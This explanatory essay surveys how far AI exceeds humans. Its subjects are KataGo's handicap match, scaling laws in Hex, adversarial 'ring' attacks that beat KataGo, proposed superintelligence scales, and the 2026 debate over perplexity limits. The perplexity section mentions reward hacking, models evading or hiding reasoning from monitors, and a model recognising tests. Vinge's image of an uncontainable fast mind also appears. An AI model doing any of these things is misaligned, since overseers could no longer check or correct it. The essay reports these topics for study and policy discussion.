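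Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the conditions helped Shin. He had five hours per game, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while he was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Before the match he had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones, even in practice (International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes his preparation and the second game). Afterwards he said he could not be confident of doing so consistently. In an earlier, larger sample of some 200 two-stone games against FineArt, another leading program, the professional Onishi Ryuhei scored around 10%, according to a post in the forum thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*. Two to three stones therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the gap between KataGo, under these conditions, and the best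 human.

That is surprisingly little for a lead of 1,500 Elo points. BobMyers understood the American rating system to assume that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 97%. Those odds correspond to leads of about 275 and 600 Elo points, so 1,500 should be worth about five stones. The handicap is probably smaller because a stone is worth more Elo points at the top. Amateurs lose dozens of points on the board through mistakes and often lose an early lead, but a program that rarely errs can turn a lead of a few points into a win nearly every time. Go as usually played also has no draws, so even a narrow lead at the end counts as a full win. A player can therefore be nearly certain to lose to KataGo while giving away only a modest number of points on the board.

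Human Go players have also improved. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of learning from AI, they would have found it difficult to compete even with a three-stone handicap.

The handicap also depends on how the stronger side plays. Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take the desperate risks that a human giving a handicap would take when behind. In *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), a strong amateur suggested that professionals might need four stones against God and six against the Devil, a program trained to provoke their typical mistakes.

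None of this shows how close KataGo is to perfect play, and people have overestimated game-playing programs before. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), players of awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, believed the game's two top programs were almost perfect. When researchers compared the programs with a database of perfect play, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

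### What more computing buys

To measure how close a program comes to perfect play, researchers need a game for which perfect play is known. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones could therefore give perfect play a rating of zero and measure how far below it every other player fell.

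He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, from tiny to fairly large, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 versions along the way and had them play about 700 million games. For each board size, he then took the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training. Between random play and perfect play, these best ratings follow a simple formula:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × b − 4,400,

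where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the width of the board. On the 9 × 9 board, 10^15 operations give a rating of −620 and 10^16 give −110. Another tenfold increase would give +400, but no player can be rated above perfect play, so the curve flattens at zero.

Each tenfold increase in training added about 500 points until ratings neared the ceiling, and each extra row and column meant that perfect play took about seven times as much training. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. Ratings rose smoothly, without the jumps Jones had thought might occur when a network found some key insight.

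In Hex, a program with twice the training of its opponent won about two games in three. Jones compares this with a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. Playing Hex may amount to picking the best strategy from a pool that grows with computing power, though Jones says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

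Search can replace training at a predictable rate. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training let a program reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search per move, until only a single step of search was left. Jones had not expected the exchange to be so easy, because search during a game usually uses far less compute than training. He suggests that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

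Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the amount of computing and, when training could run for as long as it was useful, with the logarithm of the network's size. All of these games are much smaller than Go, so the 500-point figure may not carry over. If it did, a lead of 1,500 points would take a thousand times as much computing as the opponent used, and the next 1,500 points would take another thousandfold increase.

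### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

Ratings measure average strength, whereas perfect play guarantees its result against every opponent. KataGo is far from perfect by that standard. The opponents trained in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. They get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

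More search only partly protects KataGo from the attacker, which won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Four years later, Shin needed a two-stone handicap from KataGo to win by ordinary play. Other players have used the attack against four more strong programs, including FineArt.

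KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 test games against a later network that ran only 32 simulations per move, and researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the same researchers trained new attackers against this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which detects small local patterns, with a transformer, the type that language models use.

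| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. The other attacks were variations on the ring. People barely notice the differences between these rings and handle them all equally easily, but the defended networks had not learned the general idea. Some of the attackers also took little computing to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, although it won only 4% when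 that program ran 4,096 simulations.

Because the transformer had the same weakness, the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against its equal may never face a well-executed ring attack, and so never learn to defend against one. Blocking a known attack takes little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

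### Ceilings outside games

Some limits follow from logic alone. Suppose a program must sort 1,000 items by comparing two at a time. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so some lists need at least 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977. No future system, however intelligent, can reduce that worst case by more than about 5%. In mathematics, performance on a single yes-or-no question has a ceiling because a proof cannot be better than correct, but the subject as a whole has no ceiling because there are always more theorems to prove.

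In the sciences, the available data often limit how far a system can surpass the best humans. If a drug cures about half of all patients, a trial with 100 patients measures the cure rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 patients, and better analysis of the first 100 cannot replace the other 9,900. A better scientist can still learn much more by choosing a more informative experiment or noticing that someone has already collected the relevant data.

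Forecasts of chaotic systems, such as the weather, have a stricter limit because small errors in the starting measurements grow. If errors double every two days, measurements twice as accurate extend a useful forecast by only two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate by about 20. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala considers the argument that greater intelligence would gain little because of such limits, since forecasts of human societies probably face similar problems. He accepts that the limits are real but points out that this does not show humans are anywhere near them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

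Sotala's reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the gap can be. Jones could measure the distance to perfect play in Hex because MoHex supplied the right answers, and most fields have no equivalent. Human experts offer some clues. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, physicists and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can practise the same task thousands of times.

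Poor human performance therefore has two possible explanations. Parole officers may predict badly because they seldom learn how their decisions turned out, in which case an AI trained on complete records could do far better. Or reoffending may depend mostly on events that nobody can foresee at the hearing, and then even the best possible predictor would do only slightly better than a parole officer.

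## What scales have been proposed for degrees of superhuman ability?

Elo ratings and handicap stones measure how far a Go program is ahead of the best human, but neither works for an AI system that does many kinds of task. Most of the broader scales proposed sort superhuman systems into kinds or levels, without measuring how far they exceed humans. Scales that do measure this need a unit of ability, which exists for games but not for mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for limiting how far AI exceeds people. Laboratories can calculate perplexity precisely, but it is a poor measure of how far a model is from human ability.

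Two cases show how the scales work. AlphaZero plays three board games far better than any human and can do nothing else. The language models that proved theorems in 2026, such as the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. They also write code and answer questions on almost any subject.

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

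In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) drew an early distinction between *weak* and *strong superhumanity*. A weakly superhuman mind works like a human one but much faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of planning for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the jailers, who would have little hope of keeping such a mind confined. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand dog-years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He admitted that he could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

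The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has three categories:

- A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organization.
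- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed superintelligence corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence to his strong superhumanity. Bostrom thought the differences would matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to build the other two. He reserved the word "superintelligence" for systems that greatly exceed humans in virtually all fields, which excludes chess programs such as AlphaZero. His categories still help describe where a narrower system's advantage comes from.

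AlphaZero's advantage is partly speed, since its close relative AlphaGo Zero, without looking ahead, was weaker than the program that beat Lee Sedol. But in its chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have won by judging positions better. More time doesn't close the gap for humans, either. Shin Jin-seo had several times as long per move as KataGo and still took a two-stone handicap. Both facts suggest an advantage in quality, though Vinge's comparison would need a human champion who could think a million times faster.

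The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents were fast and numerous. Each wrote about 13 million tokens in at most 88 hours, or roughly 30 words a second, about 12 times as fast as ordinary speech. It is harder to tell whether they also surpassed mathematicians in quality. They built on a method that people had developed, so a large enough group of human experts might have found the proof eventually.

### From par-human to optimal

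The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a longer list of levels on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Each level compares an AI with people in a single field. The table paraphrases the definitions and examples in the Arbital article *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that its human operators can't | Chess programs of 1966 against a master |
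| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but has some surprising moves | Chess programs of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | A home chess computer of 1991 against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs of 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice cannot improve its performance | Chess programs of about 2016 |
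| Strongly superhuman | It is far better than people, who may not understand how it wins | Go programs of 2017, which showed the first signs |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs of 2007 |

The levels do not always come in this order. For example, optimal play at noughts and crosses is not superhuman. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) allowed for this by defining a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive field. He also included a "weakly superhuman" level for a system that beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. AlphaGo fits this level better than "superhuman", since it lost a game to Lee.

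"Efficient" is the most unusual level because it depends on whether humans can identify the AI's mistakes, rather than on how strong the AI is. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares an efficient AI with a stock market. Share prices can be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month. Likewise, an efficient chess program could make mistakes, as long as no human could reliably point them out. Researchers can test this by checking whether the program plays better with a human adviser than alone. If it does, it is not efficient.

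A system can be strongly superhuman and still fail this test, as KataGo did when it missed a threat to its ring of stones that human experts could see. AlphaZero also learned by playing itself, so it may have similar weaknesses, but DeepMind never released it for outsiders to attack.

No one has shown that the models behind the 2026 proofs are efficient. OpenAI's researchers guided the Navier–Stokes run, and their advice probably helped, although measuring how much would require a run without it. "Optimal" is a useful level when the task is to prove as many important theorems as possible with a fixed amount of computing, though nobody knows the optimum for that task. It is not useful for a single theorem, because any correct proof settles it.

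### Percentiles and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put performance and breadth on separate axes in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Apart from a level 0 for systems without AI, the grid has five levels of performance:

1. *Emerging* systems are about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better.
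2. *Competent* systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
3. *Expert* systems reach at least the 90th percentile.
4. *Virtuoso* systems reach at least the 99th percentile.
5. *Superhuman* systems outperform every human.

Each level has one cell for narrow systems and one for general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaZero in the superhuman narrow cell in its version of the grid, with Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report that AlphaGo is one level lower, as a virtuoso narrow system.

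The grid does not distinguish between levels of ability above the best human. A chess program that barely beats the world champion would share a cell with one that concedes a single draw in a thousand games. The grid can therefore track AI's progress up to human level, but it is almost no help in comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master.

The theorem-proving models are also hard to place, because a general system's level depends on its performance across most tasks. A model can prove a theorem that no human could and still do worse than a typical professional at some office tasks. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to dividing systems simply into narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would separate AlphaZero from a model that is good at mathematics,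 code and chemistry, but the performance axis would still be open-ended at the top.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single line from subhuman to superhuman intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities in some fields and subhuman ones in others. The theorem-proving models fit that description well. The argument counts against assigning one level to a whole system, but not against measuring its lead at a particular task.

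*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to measure the lead across several families of tasks. Its name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale for ranking civilizations by how much energy they use. For each family of tasks, it compares the AI's average quality, q_A, with that of a team of human experts, q_H, under the same conditions:

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ.

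Here σ is the standard error of the difference, which is how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one by chance. The AI has a superhuman margin in a family if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2. Its *coverage* is the proportion of families in which it has a superhuman margin. With ten families, one of them board games, AlphaZero's coverage would be 0.1. An AI would count as superintelligent only if it had high coverage and kept improving itself at an increasing rate.

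*m* mainly measures confidence that the AI is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.82 and the experts 0.80, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 100 tasks, σ is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so *m* is 2. On 10,000 tasks, σ is 0.001 and *m* is 20, although the AI's lead is still 0.02.

### Multiples of a human gap

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, uses milestones in AI research as its scale. The earliest is the *superhuman coder*, an AI coding agent. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could check this milestone by timing agents and engineers on the same tasks.

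The later milestones concern quality. The AI Futures Model, which the same group published in December 2025, defines superintelligence by comparison with a gap between people. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If *a* stands for ability, the requirement is

a(AI) − a(best human) ≥ 2 × [a(best human) − a(median professional)].

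A *superintelligent AI researcher* has to satisfy a similar condition in AI research alone, with researchers at a leading AI company as the comparison.

AlphaZero fails the breadth requirement, but the rest of the definition can be applied to chess using Elo ratings. The best human rating is about 2,840, and a player needs 2,500 to become a grandmaster. If 2,500 stands for the median professional, the human gap is 340 points and the AI needs a lead of twice that, or 680. Regan put AlphaZero's lead at a little under 700, which is roughly at the threshold. If the median professional is rated 2,400 instead, the required lead rises to 880 and AlphaZero falls short. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than 1,500 points would be enough if the best professional is no more than 750 points above the median one, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 99 games in 100.

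Even in chess, the answer depends on the rating scale, and draws compress that scale near perfect play. Mathematics has no rating scale, and the choice of unit can change the result completely. Suppose a median mathematician would need ten months to prove a theorem and the best would need one. Measured in months, the best is nine months faster, so an AI that beat the best by twice that gap would have to be 18 months faster than someone who needs only one month, which is impossible. Measured as a ratio, the best is ten times as fast as the median. Twice that gap on a logarithmic scale would make the AI a hundred times as fast as the best, so it would have to prove the theorem in about seven hours.

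For the Navier–Stokes problem, even the ratio can't be calculated, because nobody knows how long the best mathematician would have needed. A benchmark of problems that people have solved, with records of how long each took, could provide human solving times, but it would be little help with problems that no human has solved.

### Where the scales disagree

Applied to AlphaZero and the theorem-proving models, the five main scales give the following results.

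| Scale | AlphaZero | Models that proved theorems in 2026 | Measurement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong superhumanity | Probably more than weak | Unclear | Humans with vastly more time on the same task |
| Speed, collective or quality | Too narrow to be a superintelligence; advantages in speed and quality | Clear advantages in speed and number; quality uncertain | The same model with less time and fewer copies |
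| Par-human to optimal | Strongly superhuman in Go; efficiency doubtful | Superhuman on some problems; efficiency not shown | Trials with and without human advice |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | Different levels for different tasks | Skilled adults on the same tasks |
| Twice the human gap | Near the threshold in chess; fails on breadth | No agreed unit | A unit of ability that extends beyond the best human |

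The scales disagree most about breadth. AlphaZero is in the top row of the Levels of AGI grid, yet neither Bostrom nor the AI Futures Project would call it a superintelligence. The scales also use different reference groups. Yudkowsky compares an AI with its operators or with all humans, Morris and colleagues with skilled adults, and Genewein and colleagues with large organizations. The Navier–Stokes agents could therefore be superhuman compared with any single mathematician but not with the whole profession working for another ten years.

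Levels up to the best human are easiest to measure, because researchers can give people and AI systems the same tasks. Above that, speed and efficiency are the most practical to test, since a laboratory can time its agents and withhold human advice. Strong superhumanity and quality superintelligence matter most for whether AI knowledge can exceed human understanding, but neither idea comes with a test.

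### Perplexity

Perplexity avoids many of these problems because a computer can calculate it without any human judgement. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and xᵢ is the token in position *i*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

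perplexity = e^loss.

If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average negative logarithm is about 1.39, and e^1.39 is about 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the *nat*. A fall of 0.1 nats in the loss always lowers the perplexity by about 10%, for example from 7.4 at a loss of 2.0 to 6.7 at a loss of 1.9.

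The test text must be *held out* from training, or the model could lower its loss by memorizing it. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. This minimum loss is the *entropy* of the text, and it corresponds to perfect play in Go. Perplexity mainly describes *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning later teaches the model to reason through problems and carry out tasks.

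### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that later training largely draws out what the model already learned in pretraining. On OpenAI's main test set, a held-out portion of the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5, which are low because code is fairly predictable.

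In Pachocki's most striking example, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. No one had predicted which abilities would emerge at the earlier levels either.

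Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's unreleased November model already has a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, the company would reach Pachocki's range in about two and a half to four months. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from AI.

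He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developers now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but he expects this to become less reliable as models improve. One possible milestone is a method to replace it.

Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two broader principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman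 describe perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he opposes using loss as the sole basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

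Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The table gives some of his figures as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them. Losses are comparable only within each company, because the two companies use different data and units.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
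| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude models also gained more than ten points between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, with no visible change in loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum on a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

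Over longer periods, the two measures move together. All the 2026 models in the table have much lower losses and much higher scores than the same companies' 2024 models. But this is weaker evidence for Pachocki's view than it looks, because almost everything about the models improved over those years. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. The relationship between the measures also varies. 机器之心 notes METR's finding that the index had not accelerated in 2026 by nearly as much as OpenAI's loss had fallen.

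Kaplan's next objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse than it should be. It could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. A company has more to lose by making a model look worse on a broad index, because it would have to sell a weaker model or lie about its results. This objection applies to any use of loss as a binding limit, even if every laboratory reports its figures honestly today.

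He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to combine smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Flaws in the reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the larger pretrained models did better after similar later training. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test. OpenAI's concern favours limiting pretraining, because models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too.

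His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds an index of capabilities measured after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the laboratories, with access to unreleased models. He considers the amount of computing used in training, which some laws use to decide which models they cover, a much worse guide than loss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on advanced AI.

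### Can perplexity express a distance from people?

Language models passed humans at predicting text years before they passed them at most useful work. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had people guess the next token in ordinary text. To estimate human perplexity, they also asked people how likely the real next token was compared with an alternative. The participants did worse than even small models, including the smallest version of GPT-3, which could not reliably solve school mathematics problems. People would probably do better with more time and practice, but the experiment shows that a system can be superhuman at prediction and far below human level at reasoning. A perplexity scale would therefore place the best human below models that no one would call superhuman in general, and the gap between that human and GPT-6.2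 Astra would not measure how much better Astra is at mathematics.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from longer reasoning. A model that writes out many steps before it answers can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, yet its pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI lists this among perplexity's weaknesses. Running 10,000 copies of a model instead of one can likewise increase what it accomplishes without changing its loss. The model behind the theorem-proving agents had the same perplexity whether they worked for a minute or for 88 hours. A limit on how far AI exceeds people would have to account for reasoning time and the number of copies, just as a Go program's rating depends on how long it may search.

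Laboratories are hard to compare because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a 1,000-byte passage is 250 tokens for one model and 200 longer tokens for another. If their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, but each has a total loss of 500 nats, so they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the effect of tokenization. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so both models have a loss of about 0.72 *bits per byte*.

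That conversion corrects for differences in tokens but not in test data. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's, at a loss of 0.819, only because both companies divided text the same way and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test set. A shared test set would also have to stay out of everyone's training data, and it would favour laboratories that train on similar material. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, so they may not be a good guide to how well a model handles medicine or history.

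Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a better loss does not guarantee more correct answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.01 on the other two, so it gets eight right. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 every time, so it gets none right. Yet the first model has the worse loss, 1.01 against 0.80, because its two confident mistakes add so much to its average. Real models seldom differ this sharply, but small differences in loss can hide differences in what the models get right.

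Because the minimum loss is unknown, even a comparison between two models from the same laboratory is hard to interpret. The loss fell by 0.029 from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to its internal model of November. That is about 26% of the avoidable loss if the entropy of the test data is 0.65, but only about 6% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, but nobody knows how close the models are to it.

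Supporters can reasonably answer many of these objections by saying that they never intended perplexity to be used alone. It is available before reinforcement learning begins, it does not run out of difficult questions as benchmarks do, and a sudden fall could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A limit used for this purpose doesn't have to be defined relative to humans. A company that reached an agreed loss would have to stop until it could show that it could monitor the model. However, Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, and Altman and Brockman's principle concerns how smart AI becomes relative to people. That comparison would have to come from the other evaluations, with people and models given the same tasks and rules set for how much time, help and computing each may use.

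## Can people learn what a superhuman game player knows?

People can also narrow the gap between themselves and a superhuman system by studying how it plays. Chess players have tried this since the 1970s and Go players since AlphaGo. They have learned new openings and plans, and four leading grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing examples. But the longest wins computers have found in chess still baffle grandmasters, and the successful studies tested only a small, carefully chosen part of the programs' knowledge.

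### Chess endings worked out backwards

An *endgame tablebase* lists perfect play for every chess position with a given small set of pieces. A program can build one without any judgement about chess:

1. It generates all the positions and marks those in which Black is in checkmate.
2. It marks every position in which White can reach one of these with a single move.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position from step 2.
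4. It keeps alternating between White's positions, where one good move is enough, and Black's, where every move has to fail, until it finds no more. It then does the same for Black's wins. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king and queen against a lone king on c8. The queen covers the row in front of Black's king, and White moves the king to c6. Black can only step to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The program has already marked the positions after both Black moves as wins in one for White, so it marks the position after White's king move as lost for Black and the position before that move as a win in two for White. This ending has fewer than 40,000 positions, while the seven-piece tables, complete since 2018, cover about 424 trillion.

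In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a tablebase to test the grandmaster Walter Browne. Players regarded queen against rook as a routine win, and Browne had the queen in a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. Thompson's program defended in ways Browne did not expect, and he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again about two weeks later and captured the rook on the 50th move. He had learned enough to win, but his play was still far from perfect.

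The endgame of two bishops against a knight was a greater surprise. Since 1851 players had believed that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a defensive position near a corner. Thompson's tablebase showed in the 1980s that the bishops can break this defence and generally win, although it can take 66 moves. Anyone can learn this result, and a specialist can look up how the bishops drive the knight out. Finding a plan for the dozens of moves that follow is much harder, because the table gives the right move in each position but no reason for it.

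With more pieces, the wins become stranger. The longest stretches without a capture or a pawn move exceed 80 moves with five pieces, 240 with six and 510 with seven. The chess authorities relaxed the 50-move limit on such stretches for some endings, then dropped the exceptions when computers kept finding longer wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would be no better at the long six-piece wins than someone who had learned the game the day before.

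### The human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*, Donald Michie (1982), a British pioneer of AI, offered a way to think about this failure. Researchers usually wanted machine learning to make information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to obtain. Michie added that users should be able to understand the information.

A tablebase plays an ending almost entirely from stored answers, while a search program stores little and calculates a great deal. People can store and calculate only modest amounts. Someone who looked at one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 13 million years to get through the seven-piece tables. People therefore rely on concepts and rules of thumb, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, each of which covers a huge number of positions. Michie's *human window* is the range between the two extremes in which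 a person can hold a method in mind and work through it. He argued that machine knowledge must fit this window for people to use and check it.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Hayes-Michie later used chess endings in work on representing human concepts in machines and developing such concepts automatically from examples.

The window is a good explanation of why people learn so little from tablebases, but they may be able to learn more from other superhuman players. A tablebase contains no concepts, only a stored answer for each position it covers. AlphaZero's network can't store an answer for every position, so it has to pick out features that many positions share, and people may be able to use some of them.

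### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

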